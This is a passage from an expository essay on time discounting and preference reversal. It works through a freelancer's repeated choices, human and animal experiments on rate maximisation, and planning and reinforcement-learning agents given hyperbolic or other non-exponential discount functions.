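| 4 months and 1 month, alternating | $40 | $42.86 |

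She should wait in the first environment and take the $100 in the second. This static reversal maximises her income. Adamou and colleagues calculated that the switch comes at a horizon of two months, because in two-month rounds she earns $50 a month over the long run, exactly what the extra month of waiting pays.

But when the two versions alternate, she should wait in both. Waiting only in the four-month rounds would earn her $41.67 a month, slightly less than always waiting. Her long-run rate and the pay for the extra month are now the same in both versions. A static reversal is therefore optimal between environments with different long-run rates, but not between two offers within the same environment.

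Within one environment, then, the long-run rule is stationary, although it does not look like exponential discounting. It subtracts a fixed amount, ρ, for every month of waiting, so a payment x after t months is worth x − ρt. This does not contradict Strotz's theorem, which is about discount functions that multiply the value of a payment. The rule also ranks payments in the same order as e^x × e^(−ρt), so an observer could describe Fiona as an exponential discounter with an unusual utility function for money.

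### The discount function of a rate maximiser

An observer who does not know that an agent is following the long-run rule might still try to fit a discount function to its choices. Sutlief and colleagues obtain this function by dividing their formula for the equivalent immediate reward by the size of the delayed reward, r. If the reward takes a time t, and the agent earns at a rate ρ_out during the time τ between choices, the result is

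(1 − ρ_out t / r) / (1 + t / τ).

They call the forgone earnings in the numerator the opportunity cost. The denominator reflects what they call the apportionment cost, which arises because a longer pursuit takes up more of the agent's total time.

For example, suppose Fiona earns $20 during a one-month break between projects. During the five months of the $150 project she could have earned $100 outside, so the project gains her $50. The project and break together last six times as long as the break alone, so she divides by six and values the project at $8.33 paid immediately. She would earn $28.33 a month whether she took the project or the immediate payment. By the same calculation, the $100 project is worth $4.

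The hyperbolic part of the discount function has steepness 1/τ, so the same agent looks more patient when its breaks are longer. If it keeps earning its outside income during the pursuit, there is no opportunity cost and the function is purely hyperbolic.

The "delay effect" is a static reversal. A longer delay lowers the agent's long-run rate whichever option it takes, until the extra time pays more than that rate. With her $20 break, Fiona switches at a horizon of 1.4 months. Beyond five months, she would earn more from further breaks than from the $100 project, so she would turn the project down if it were offered alone. Beyond 6.5 months, she would turn down both options.

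Sutlief and colleagues conclude that preference reversal is not a sign of irrationality, and that an agent would err by reversing at a longer or shorter delay than the optimal one. Their analysis compares worlds whose delay is the same in every round, so it covers static reversals between environments. It does not cover an agent that changes its choice partway through a round, and their choice rule gives an agent no reason to do so.

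### Long-run planning with savings

If Fiona has savings that grow at 5% a month, she can't choose between the payments by comparing long-run growth rates. Fixed payments eventually become negligible beside compounding savings, so her wealth will end up growing at 5% a month whichever payments she takes. The payments still affect how much she has at any given date, and to compare them on that basis, she should discount each series exponentially at 5% a month.

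In four-month rounds, an endless series of $150 payments is worth about $528 at the start and one of $100 payments about $452, so she should wait. If the first payment comes after one month instead, the figures are about $1,426 and $1,950, so she should take the $100. These are the same choices as without savings. Because she discounts exponentially, she has no reason to change her mind during a round. The freelancer who discounts by the hybrid function does change her mind and ends up with less money.

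If the payments grow in proportion to Fiona's savings, they don't become negligible. Each payment then adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of her wealth, and her original rule applies to those amounts instead of to dollars.

### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that together are certain to leave an agent worse off, even though it accepts each one willingly. It works against Fiona if she re-evaluates her choices from the present moment. Suppose she holds a contract that pays $100 in month 4.

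1. Today, a trader offers to exchange it for $126 in month 5. That is $25.20 a month against $25, so she accepts.
2. Three months later, the $126 is two months away and is worth $63 a month to her. The trader offers $64 in month 4 instead, which is $64 a month, so she accepts again.

Fiona receives $64 in month 4, when she would have received $100 if she had never traded. The trader collects the $100, pays her the $64 and keeps $36 without putting up any money. The $64 and the $100 would arrive in the same month, so Fiona is worse off however she feels about waiting.

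The trader could continue. In month 3, Fiona would exchange the $64 for $129 in month 5, and half a month later she would exchange the $129 for $43.50 in month 4.

The money pump does not work if Fiona follows the long-run rule. With a long-run rate of $30 a month, she asks for at least $130 to wait from month 4 to month 5, whether the trader asks her today or in month 3. The trader cannot profit because her price stays the same.

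Fiona could also protect herself by foreseeing the second trade. She would then compare $64 with $100 in the same month and refuse the first offer. But foresight does not get her the $150, because she also knows that she would give it up in month 3. At the start of the round, she would therefore pay up to $25 of the $150 for a contract she could not cancel, which an agent that follows the long-run rule would not need.

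### Does rationality require exponential discounting?

Strotz's theorem is about keeping to plans, and only the threat of exploitation turned it into a norm. In 1982, Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein derived exponential discounting from five axioms, of which stationarity is the crucial one. Callender quotes a textbook that calls these axioms the "axioms of rationality for time discounting".

Stationarity concerns preferences on a single date, so by itself it doesn't determine whether an agent can be exploited. Callender therefore rebuilds the case for exponential discounting from two other premises before rejecting it. One is that preferences should be time consistent, because other people can exploit an agent whose preferences are not. The other is that preferences should be time invariant, because a date is not in itself a reason to value something more. Together these premises imply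 stationarity, and so exponential discounting.

Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, derives both premises from temporal neutrality, the view that a good's position in time does not matter in itself. Time consistency follows if an event's distance from the present does not matter, and time invariance follows if calendar dates do not matter. Together they imply that the discount function is exponential, but they do not determine the rate, which could be very high or zero.

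Callender makes three main objections to treating the result as a general standard:

- **Exploitation.** An agent can be open to exploitation without being irrational. Someone has to know that the agent will switch, and at what prices, and then make the right offers. A draft of the later paper, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, imagines someone who discounts by 5% in every period except one, in which the figure is 4.99%. This person is inconsistent, but may have good reason to think that nobody will ever take advantage of it.
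- **Changing preferences.** People learn, forget and acquire new tastes. Someone who buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems strange rather than rational.
- **Time and what comes with it.** Time invariance is plausible only for "pure" time preferences, which have nothing to do with anything else that changes over time. But people age and expect to die, and it is hard to say what their preferences would be if they did not.

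An exponential discounter, moreover, can stick faithfully to a terrible plan, such as spending a fortune in one weekend.

These objections do not help Fiona much. Callender accepts that exponential discounting may be the right standard when the agent and its circumstances stay nearly the same, as when someone sets an alarm clock for the next morning. Fiona's round is such a case, since her aims, payments and prospects are the same in month 3 as at the start. Her loss also does not depend on a trader, because she wants a higher income and switching by itself loses her $5 a month.

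This also means that the case against Fiona's switch does not need a general standard of rationality. An agent that cared more about being paid soon than about its long-run income could make the same choices without failing by its own criterion, although the trader could still exploit it.

Replying to Callender in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene agrees that if discounting is rationally permissible at all, non-exponential discounting is too, but argues that the correct standard is to not discount for time. Fiona's long-run rule is compatible with this standard, because it subtracts $30 for each month of waiting to account for the $30 she could earn in that month, not because later money matters less.

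In *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, Smartt (2021) defends the premise that preferences should not depend arbitrarily on time. Smartt argues that this principle applies to more than pure time preferences, and that we should not give up a constraint on an agent's preferences just because those preferences are hard to discover. *Pure and Impure Time Preferences* adds evidence from attitudes to past events, which suggests that people's pure time preferences, if the notion makes sense, differ more than philosophers had thought.

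Katie Steele's reply bears most directly on Fiona. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, Steele argues that Strotz meant to assume time invariance and to count any importance of the date as part of the good itself. Strotz's birthday champagne is then a different good from champagne the day after. The remaining worry is about preferences that switch merely because time has passed, and Callender agrees that this is the real concern. Fiona's switch in month 3 is of this kind.

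### Consistent discounting without the exponential

An agent can also avoid such switches without discounting exponentially if it attaches its weights to fixed dates. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) studies agents that act and receive rewards in numbered cycles. Each cycle k has a weight, such as 1 / (k(k + 1)), that stays the same as the cycle approaches. The relative weight of two cycles therefore never changes, and the agent keeps to its plans.

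Suppose each cycle is a month. The weights of months 4 and 5 are 1/20 and 1/30, so the agent is indifferent between $100 in month 4 and $150 in month 5, and it stays indifferent as those months approach. The weights of months 14 and 15 are 1/210 and 1/240, so $150 in month 15 is worth as much to the agent as $131.25 in month 14, and it chooses to wait for the $150 rather than take $100 in month 14. The agent becomes more patient with age, which violates time invariance, but its preference between any given pair of payments does not change.

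Hutter contrasts this with an agent that always looks a fixed number of cycles ahead. Suppose the agent can collect a reward only once, and collecting in cycle k yields (k − 1)/k. An agent that looks two cycles ahead always finds it slightly better to collect in the next cycle than in this one, so it never collects. This is the opposite of Fiona's error, which is to give in too early. Planning for an infinite future does not solve the problem, because a later cycle always offers a larger reward. The long-run rate is therefore a good guide to Fiona's repeated choice, but not to every problem.

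For repeated choices, discounting and the long-run rate can lead to the same answer. Hutter proves that if an agent's average reward and its discounted future value (a weighted average of future rewards) both converge over time, they converge to the same limit. This holds for any bounded sequence of rewards, as long as the weights never increase and have a finite sum.

If Fiona takes the $150 in every round, her average reward settles at $30 a month. Under exponential discounting, her future value never settles, because it rises as each payment approaches and falls after she receives it. With the weights 1 / (k(k + 1)), she looks further ahead as she gets older, until she is averaging over many rounds. The value of always taking the $150 then approaches $30 a month and the value of always taking the $100 approaches $25, so she eventually ranks the two policies in the same order as under the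 long-run rule.

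## Experiments with people and animals

Fiona's switch in month 3 lowers her income, so an agent that behaved like her would be bad at pursuing growth. Do people and animals that reverse their preferences behave like her, and do they maximise a rate at all?

### Asking the same students twice

Halevy ran a dynamic experiment in economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia. First-year students had to attend every week anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. In week 0, each student chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. The smallest later amount a student accepted measured their impatience. The students also chose between $100 in week 4 and the same range of amounts in week 5. In week 4, when that $100 had become immediate, they made this second choice again.

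A student's answers are stationary if the two given in week 0 match, time invariant if the two about immediate money match, and time consistent if the two about weeks 4 and 5 match.

| Properties that the student's answers satisfied | Students (of 117) |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 (35%) |
| Time consistency only | 15 (13%) |
| Stationarity only | 25 (21%) |
| Time invariance only | 12 (10%) |
| None | 24 (21%) |

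By this count 56 students, or 48%, were time-consistent. The later amounts rose in steps of a dollar, so a student who was nearly indifferent could easily give answers a dollar apart. If such answers count as equal, the share rises to 60%. Of the 61 students with inconsistent choices, 25 had stationary preferences. With the one-dollar tolerance, 24 out of 47 did.

A one-day experiment tests only stationarity, so it would have given the wrong result for 40 of these students: the 25 who were stationary but changed their answers later, and the 15 who looked as if they would reverse but did not. Most studies have lasted only one day and, as Halevy points out, have assumed time invariance without testing it.

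Dynamic experiments are harder to run, partly because the same people have to come back and every way of paying them has a drawback. If the experimenter pays for both answers, people may choose one early and one late payment to even out their income. If the second choice comes as a surprise, they may wonder what other surprises are coming. In the main experiment, Halevy tossed a coin to decide which answer counted, which might have tempted students to give the same answer twice as a hedge. Halevy therefore ran another version with 59 students, in which only the later answer counted and the students didn't know in advance what the second session would involve. The time-consistent share was similar, at 42%, or 56% with the tolerance.

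Only 3 of the 117 students reversed as Fiona does, with time-invariant preferences and less patience as the payments approached. In the other version, 5 of the 59 did. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 37 were less willing to wait in week 4 than they had planned to be, but a majority this small could be due to chance. Eighteen of the 37 had refused every later amount in at least one of the choices involving an immediate $100. Halevy suggests that students like these were short of cash, a change in circumstances that the passing of time alone would not explain.

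### One offer or two

Animals are more plausible rate maximisers, since an animal that gathers food faster is more likely to survive. In the studies that Sutlief and colleagues review, animals are nearly optimal when they accept or refuse a single offer. They take it if it gives more reward per unit of time than they would get otherwise. But when they choose between two offers, they too often take the smaller, sooner one when waiting would bring them more in the long run.

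The clearest cases are experiments in which every round lasts the same amount of time. An animal that takes the smaller reward gets it sooner but then waits longer for the next round, so the larger reward always gives the higher long-run rate. Animals still often choose the smaller one, as Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014) recount in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*. Some biologists concluded that animals divide each reward by the time until it arrives and ignore the time afterwards.

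This is Fiona's rule. Its defenders argued that it serves animals well in the wild, where they rarely have to choose between options with different waits after the reward. But experiments on choices between two rewards consistently find that the steepness of discounting is finite, whereas the rule implies that it is infinite. So animals do show static reversals, but not at the horizons the rule predicts.

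Kane, Bornstein and colleagues questioned whether animals are better at foraging than at delayed choice. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (2019), they gave rats both kinds of task. In the foraging task, a rat pressed a lever for sugar water and got a little less each time. It could leave at any point by poking its nose into a hole at the back of the chamber, and after a travel delay it could start again at a fresh lever. To maximise its long-run rate of reward, a rat should leave when the next press would yield less sugar water per second than its session average.

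Eight rats took part in the first four comparisons below and another eight in the last.

| Change | Best response | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|
| Travel delay of 30 seconds instead of 10 | Stay longer | 1.9 more presses |
| Reward shrinks twice as fast | Leave earlier | 2.6 fewer presses |
| All rewards and delays doubled | No change | 1.9 more presses |
| 3 seconds of a 15-second round moved from after the reward to before it | No change | 2.3 fewer presses |
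| Delay after the reward of 12 seconds instead of about 3 | Leave earlier | 1.4 fewer presses |

The rats usually adjusted in the right direction but stayed too long. In the first three comparisons, they averaged 2.0 to 4.4 more presses than was optimal. They also responded to two changes that left the best policy the same. Moving three seconds from after the reward to before it did not affect the reward rate, yet the rats became less willing to stay.

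The second group of rats then chose between 40 microlitres of sugar water after one second and up to 120 microlitres after up to six seconds. In one version of the task, a longer wait made the round longer. In the other, Kane and colleagues shortened the delay after the reward so that a longer wait did not lengthen the round. A rate maximiser would ignore the wait in the second version, whereas an animal that disregarded everything after the reward would behave the same way in both. The rats matched neither prediction, because longer waits put them off in both versions, but the effect was more than a third weaker in the second (a slope of −0.15 instead of −0.24 in a logistic regression).

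The best-fitting model for both tasks in Kane and colleagues' comparison was a form of quasi-hyperbolic discounting that adds together two exponential functions, one falling quickly and one slowly. For three of the eight rats, the discount function estimated from foraging predicted delayed choices better than the one estimated from delayed choices. But for every rat, the function estimated from delayed choices predicted foraging worse than the one estimated from foraging. The two tasks seem to share a bias, but one set of parameters doesn't fully describe both.

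### Misjudging the time between choices

To explain why animals do well with one offer and badly with two, Sutlief and colleagues suggest that animals judge reward rates correctly but give too little weight to the time they spend outside the option they are considering. They call this the Malapportionment Hypothesis.

Suppose Fiona can choose a project that pays $100 after one month or one that pays $150 after two, and after either project she spends two months doing odd jobs at $20 a month. Including the odd jobs, the $100 project earns her $140 every three months, or $46.67 a month, and the $150 project earns her $190 every four months, or $47.50 a month, so she should wait. But if she perceives the odd jobs as taking only one month and paying $20 in total, the figures become $60 and $56.67 a month, and she takes the $100.

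The same mistake does not affect her decision when she has only one offer. To decide whether to accept the $150 project, she only needs to compare the $75 a month it pays with the $20 a month she earns from odd jobs. She has halved both the time and the earnings for odd jobs, so she still gets their rate right. If she had halved only the time, she would believe that odd jobs paid $40 a month, and she would refuse some projects that she should accept. For this reason, Sutlief and colleagues argue that the error must lie in how animals weight the time and not in how they judge the rates.

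The hypothesis also predicts that preferences will reverse at the wrong horizon. If Fiona counts the full two-month break, she should switch to the $100 when it is 0.8 months away. If she counts only half of the break, she switches when the $100 is still 1.4 months away.

Sutlief and colleagues ran no experiment. They chose the hypothesis because it fits the pattern in earlier studies, so that pattern cannot also serve as an independent test. Other studies offer some support, having found that animals become more patient when experimenters mark the delay after a reward with a signal or end it with a small extra reward. Kane and colleagues' experiments with rats provide mixed evidence. The rats gave more weight to time before a reward than after it, as the hypothesis would suggest. But if they had underestimated the delay after the reward, lengthening it should have made them overstay by more,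 and Kane and colleagues found no clear increase. The estimated difference was 0.34 presses, with a standard error of 0.29, so eight rats were too few to rule out a modest effect.

### People with a limited amount of time

People can come close to the best long-run policy if they experience the delays and practise. In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues (2006) gave 20 people 700 steps of 1.5 seconds each to earn as much as they could. In each round, participants could work towards 5 yen or 20 yen by filling in one of two squares on a screen. The number of black patches in each square showed how long it would take to fill, and changed from round to round. Time spent on one reward left less time for the others, and participants kept what they earned.

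Schweighofer and colleagues calculated that the best policy was to take the 20 yen whenever the extra wait was below a fixed limit, however long the wait for the 5 yen. Under this policy, each additional second of waiting for the smaller reward adds one second to the longest acceptable wait for the larger one. Under hyperbolic discounting it would add four seconds, because the larger reward is four times as big. The participants' average was 1.1 seconds. Fourteen of the 20 participants were indistinguishable from exponential discounters, four were fairly close, and two were nearer to hyperbolic. The average discount factor, 0.77, was also optimal.

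Schweighofer and colleagues describe this as exponential discounting, but the long-run rule would produce the same choices, because it also sets a fixed limit on how long to wait for the extra 15 yen. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the rewards were always 5 and 20 yen. If the amounts had varied, the limit would have depended on their difference under the long-run rule and on their ratio under exponential discounting. Either way, most participants did not follow Fiona's rule, and neither policy would make them reverse their preference as both rewards drew closer.

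### Additive and multiplicative gambles

Experiments on risk have tested more directly whether people maximise growth. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) gave 18 people 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) on each of two days. They watched a set of images change their wealth. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other, each multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. The participants then made 312 choices between gambles. Each gamble was a coin toss between two images.

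Meder and colleagues measured risk aversion on a scale where a growth maximiser scores 0 on the additive day, when it chooses by expected money, and 1 on the multiplicative day, when it chooses by expected log wealth. A person with a fixed attitude to risk would score the same on both days. The participants' most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, and the average increase was 1.00, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17.

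The evidence from the additive day is weaker than these averages suggest. In 25 of the 312 choices, the two rules favour different gambles. On the multiplicative day, growth maximisers should choose the gamble with the higher expected log wealth, and participants did so 72% of the time in these cases. On the additive day, growth maximisers should avoid that gamble, but participants chose it 49% of the time.

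Critics also objected to the design, because participants could not see their wealth while choosing, only ten of their gambles were played out at the end of each day, and the training sequences differed between days in more than the type of growth. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022), Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues ran another experiment and found the shift only when people had to decide quickly.

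Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, repeated the test with 58 people and a preregistered plan. Participants could see their wealth throughout, and every choice changed it immediately. Nobody told them that the two sessions worked differently. The group estimates of risk aversion were 0.10 for additive gambles and 1.06 for multiplicative ones, and all 58 people were more risk-averse with the multiplicative gambles. The increase was about six times its standard deviation across people, but the statistical model behind this ratio makes people look more alike by pulling individual estimates towards the group average.

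People still differed in how cautious they were, and those who were more cautious with additive gambles also tended to be more cautious with multiplicative ones, with a correlation of 0.44. Skjold and colleagues, who include Peters, conclude that a full theory must account for both circumstances and personality.

This matters for a dispute in *Econ Journal Watch*. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that the research programme of Peters and others is traditional growth optimisation with a new philosophical justification, and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. In the same issue, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) reply that Ford and Kay wrongly take the theory to apply only where there is no measurable uncertainty. They point to laboratory experiments in which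 the theory's predictions differ from those of expected utility theory.

The later replication partly supports both sides. People adapted to the type of growth much as the theory predicts, but some of the variation between them was specific to the individual. Only the argument about psychology is relevant to Adamou and colleagues' discounting model, which involves no risk and leaves out personality.

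### Do the horizon and wealth affect discounting as predicted?

The gambling experiments did not test the discounting model, because nobody had to choose between an earlier and a later payment. Skjold and colleagues identify only two previous experiments that controlled the type of growth, one by Meder and one by Vanhoyweghen, and both concerned risk. A direct test would vary the horizon H and check whether the steepness of discounting equals 1/H. It would also vary people's wealth and whether they must wait for one payment before pursuing the next.

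Halevy's data allow a rough check of the horizon prediction. Given a choice between $100 in four weeks and a larger payment in five, Fiona would need $125 to wait, while the students needed about $104 on average. The later payment on offer never exceeded $110, so Fiona would have taken the earlier payment every time. Only 3 of the 117 students did so.

But under the model, these students should behave like Denise, the day labourer, rather than Fiona. Being paid in week 4 did not bring their next opportunity forward, so their time frame was fixed and they should have asked for a week's interest at most. Four per cent a week is far more than a savings account pays. On average, then, the students were less patient than the model predicts for a fixed time frame, but more patient than it predicts for someone in Fiona's position.

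Better evidence supports the general claim that circumstances affect steepness. Sutlief and colleagues cite experiments in which discounting was steeper when the gaps between rounds were shorter. They also note that people discount more steeply when they have to sit through the delay than when they answer questions about money and could do other things while waiting for it. Both results are consistent with long-run rate maximisation, but neither shows that steepness equals 1/H.

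The model predicts that a poorer agent with an adaptive time frame will more often take the earlier payment. The students who refused every later amount may have been poor, but Halevy inferred their shortage of cash from their choices and did not measure their wealth. Someone with rent to pay would also take the money now, without comparing growth rates. An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly giving people different starting balances and preventing them from spending any money until the experiment ended.

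## Planning agents that are given a non-exponential discount function

The designer of an artificial planning agent chooses its discount function and can then see which choices follow from it, whereas experimenters have to infer the discount function of a student or a rat from its choices. Most of the functions given to the agents below come from psychology or economics. None of these agents came to discount hyperbolically by maximising growth, as Fiona does, so their behaviour shows how a discount function affects a planner but not where such a function might come from.

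### Reusing tomorrow's plan

A planning agent has a model of its environment, which gives the reward and the new situation that each action leads to. It could add up the discounted rewards of every possible sequence of actions, but there are usually far too many sequences. Most planners work backwards instead. They find the best last action for each situation, then the best second-to-last action given that one, and so on. The value of an action is then

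reward now + γ × value of the best plan from the next step onwards,

where γ is the exponential discount factor for one step. This is the Bellman equation. Most reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial and error which actions bring reward, relies on the same equation but estimates the values from experience.

The shortcut works because exponential discounting shrinks every reward in tomorrow's plan by the same factor when the agent considers it today. The plan that will be best tomorrow is therefore also the best way to continue today's plan. With any other function of delay, the rewards shrink by different factors, so the agent may want its later self to follow a plan that the later self will reject.

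*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an agent that can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. If it buys the membership, it can exercise at the next step, for −16, or go home. If it exercises, it receives 30 one step later. The agent discounts a reward t steps away by a factor of 1 / (1 + t). At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so this is the best plan. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

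An exponential agent would not change its plan, because the value it assigns at the start to exercising would be γ times the value it assigns once it has the membership.

### Which discount functions are time-consistent

Strotz's theorem covers functions of distance from the present. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended it to agents whose discounting changes with age. At each age k, such an agent has a list of weights, one for every later step t. The agent is time-consistent in all environments if and only if, for each age k, there is a number α_k such that

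d_t^k = α_k d_t^1 for every step t from k onwards,

where d_t^k is the weight that the agent gives to step t at age k. In other words, each list must be a rescaled copy of the first one.

One half of the proof is immediate, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change how the agent ranks its plans. For the other half, Lattimore and Hutter offer the agent two rewards at different dates, sized so that it is indifferent between them at first. It stays indifferent at a later age only if the ratio between the two weights stays the same. This holds for any pair of dates, so the whole list of weights can change only by a common factor.

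| Weight that an agent of age k gives to step t | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|
| Exponential: γ^(t − k) | Yes |
| Hyperbolic: 1 / (1 + κ(t − k)) | No |
| Equal for the next m steps, then zero | No |
| Equal until a fixed date, then zero | Yes |
| Power: t^(−β), with β above 1 | Yes |

The two consistent functions at the bottom of the table attach weights to dates, as Hutter's 1 / (k(k + 1)) does. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead use the inconsistent function in the middle row. Lattimore and Hutter say this seldom causes serious trouble, presumably because few strategy games keep offering a better reward for waiting one more move.

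Small departures from consistency also do little damage. Measured by the agent's first list of discount weights, the loss from changing its plans is at most the total difference between the lists it uses. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function can therefore cause only a small loss.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

If an agent's weights change over time, so does the plan it ranks best, and the designer has to decide how the agent should handle this. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and Skalse and Abate define three kinds.

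| Planner | How it chooses | At the gym | Value judged at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Follows the plan that was best at the start | Buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Takes the first step of the plan that is best from now, as if its later selves will carry out the rest | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Works out what its later selves will do and picks the best action given that | Goes home immediately | 0 |

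Fiona is a naive planner when she re-evaluates from the present. Skalse and Abate prove that the three kinds of policy are the same under exponential discounting.

A resolute planner may have to keep track of time, because its original plan can call for different actions in the same situation depending on when the planner reaches it. In any task that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, naive and sophisticated planners each have a policy that depends only on the current situation, so they don't need to keep track of time.

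Lattimore and Hutter model the sophisticated planner as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses a single action and judges the outcome by its own weights. A solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no player would want to depart from at its own step, given what the others will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions, but there may be several.

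Lattimore and Hutter show this with Hutter's agent, which looks two steps ahead. The reward it can collect grows over time, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, and a naive agent never collects it. The sophisticated version has two equilibria, one in which its players are ready to collect at every odd step and one in which they are ready at every even step. A player should wait if it expects the next one to collect, and collect now if it expects the next one to wait. The first equilibrium yields 1/2 and the second yields 2/3. Here the first player can bring about the better equilibrium by waiting, but in general different equilibria may suit different players. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

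### A planner that procrastinates

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated planner that procrastinated. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or move along a path that gave no reward until the sixth step, which gave 1,000. It knew the environment exactly and searched up to ten steps ahead. Over 200 steps, an agent that always followed the path earned 33,000, and one that always took the small reward earned 792.

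Lamont and colleagues tried eleven values of the hyperbolic parameter κ, from 1.0 to 3.0. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the agent's plan one step earlier. The agent took no inconsistent actions at ten of the values. Below 1.8 it always took the small reward and planned to keep taking it, and above 1.8 it always followed the path. At 1.8, all 200 actions were inconsistent, because the agent planned each time to take the small reward once more and then set off for the 1,000. It never set off, and it earned 792.

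An agent procrastinates in this way only if starting at the next step looks better both than starting now and than never starting. For an exponential agent this is impossible. If starting now is worth V, starting one step later is worth 4 + γV, and never starting is worth 4 / (1 − γ). The middle option is a weighted average of the other two, because

4 + γV = (1 − γ) × 4 / (1 − γ) + γ × V,

so it cannot be better than both. In the simulation, exponential agents accordingly had no inconsistent actions at any setting.

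Hyperbolic values do not average in this way, but whether the agent procrastinates depends on the rewards as well as the discount function. Suppose that the reward of 1,000 arrives after five steps if the agent starts now, and after six if it first takes a small reward of 4. With κ = 1, starting now is worth about 167 and starting later about 147, so the agent starts now. With κ = 10, the values are about 19.6 and 20.4, so it puts off starting, and will do so again at the next step. If the small reward is only 1, the value of starting later falls to about 17.4, and the agent with κ = 10 starts immediately.

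In this formula, a higher κ means steeper discounting and so less reason to start. Lamont and colleagues report the opposite pattern, with short-sighted behaviour at lower values of κ, so their result does not support using 1.8 as a threshold for other hyperbolic agents.

Another agent used power discounting, with weights of t^(−1.01). It took the small reward for about 100 steps, then began to collect the large one at shorter and shorter intervals, and ended up following the path all the time. Its behaviour changed because an agent with these weights becomes more far-sighted as it ages, and none of its actions were inconsistent. The exponential agent with γ = 0.5 also wavered between the two rewards, but for a different reason. Their values were so close that the search, which relied on random samples, probably could not rank them reliably.

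### Hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, brought hyperbolic discounting to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the values. The usual learning methods need a constant γ. Fedus and colleagues got round this by writing the hyperbolic function as a weighted average of exponential ones:

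1 / (1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γ^t dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1).

When k = 1, every γ between 0 and 1 has equal weight. The average of γ is then 1/2 and the average of γ² is 1/3, which are the hyperbolic discount factors for one and two steps, and the same match holds for longer delays. The value of a policy is a sum of discounted rewards, so its hyperbolic value is the same weighted average of its exponential values. In practice, the network learned values for ten discount factors at once, and the agent acted on the weighted sum of those values.

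Fedus and colleagues justified the hyperbolic function with a result the biologist Peter Sozou published in 1998. Suppose an agent faces a constant risk of dying before it collects a reward, but does not know how large the risk is. If its uncertainty about the risk follows an exponential distribution, its chance of surviving to time t is 1 / (1 + kt).

They tested this in a simple environment called Pathworld, where longer paths lead to larger rewards and the risk per step varies between episodes. With its discount parameter k set to match the environment, the hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002. The lowest error with a single exponential discount factor was 0.566. A well-tuned exponential agent still chose the best path, so in this case the better estimates did not lead to a better decision.

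The main benchmark was a set of Atari video games. The hyperbolic agent outperformed Rainbow, a strong standard agent, on 14 of 19 games. But a second agent, which learned values for the same ten discount factors and then acted on a single exponential discount factor, did about equally well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning over several time scales at once, with no significant gain from acting hyperbolically.

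These experiments do not show whether the trained agent reversed its preferences. In Pathworld it made one decision per episode, so it could not reverse it later. In the Atari games, Fedus and colleagues compared scores and did not check whether the agent kept to its earlier plans. Kobayashi (2021), in *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework*, tried another approximation, in which the discount factor falls as the expected value rises. This method did better than standard learning on one control task and worse on another, and Kobayashi did not test for reversals either.

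### Discounting from the start of the task

Later work changed the point from which the agent measures time. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, developed a theory for agents that act in continuous time with any discount function S(t), which they interpret as the probability that the task is still running at time t. An agent that has reached time t knows that the task has lasted until then, so it gives a later time τ the weight S(τ) / S(t). In the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation, the constant discount rate becomes the current risk that the task will end. For the hyperbolic function

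S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/β₀)^(α₀),

this risk is α₀ / (β₀ + t). It falls with time because each moment that the agent survives is evidence that the risk is low.

Suppose both parameters are 1, so that S(t) = 1 / (1 + t), and the agent faces the choice between $100 in four weeks and $150 in five. At the start, the factor between the two payments is S(5) / S(4) = 5/6, which makes the $150 worth $125, so the agent waits. Four weeks later the factor is still S(5) / S(4), so it still waits. The psychologists' hyperbolic discounter instead measures delays from the new date, uses S(1) / S(0) = 1/2, and takes the $100. It ignores four weeks of evidence about the risk, much as Fiona leaves out the months she has already waited. Uncertainty about a constant risk can therefore justify a static reversal but not a dynamic one.

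Schultheis and colleagues report "preference reversals" in their simulations. In one, an agent with a regular income spent it at first and later switched to investing it. But the agent followed a policy that was optimal from the start, so the switch was not a dynamic reversal in Halevy's sense. The switch was also from impatience to patience, the opposite of Fiona's.

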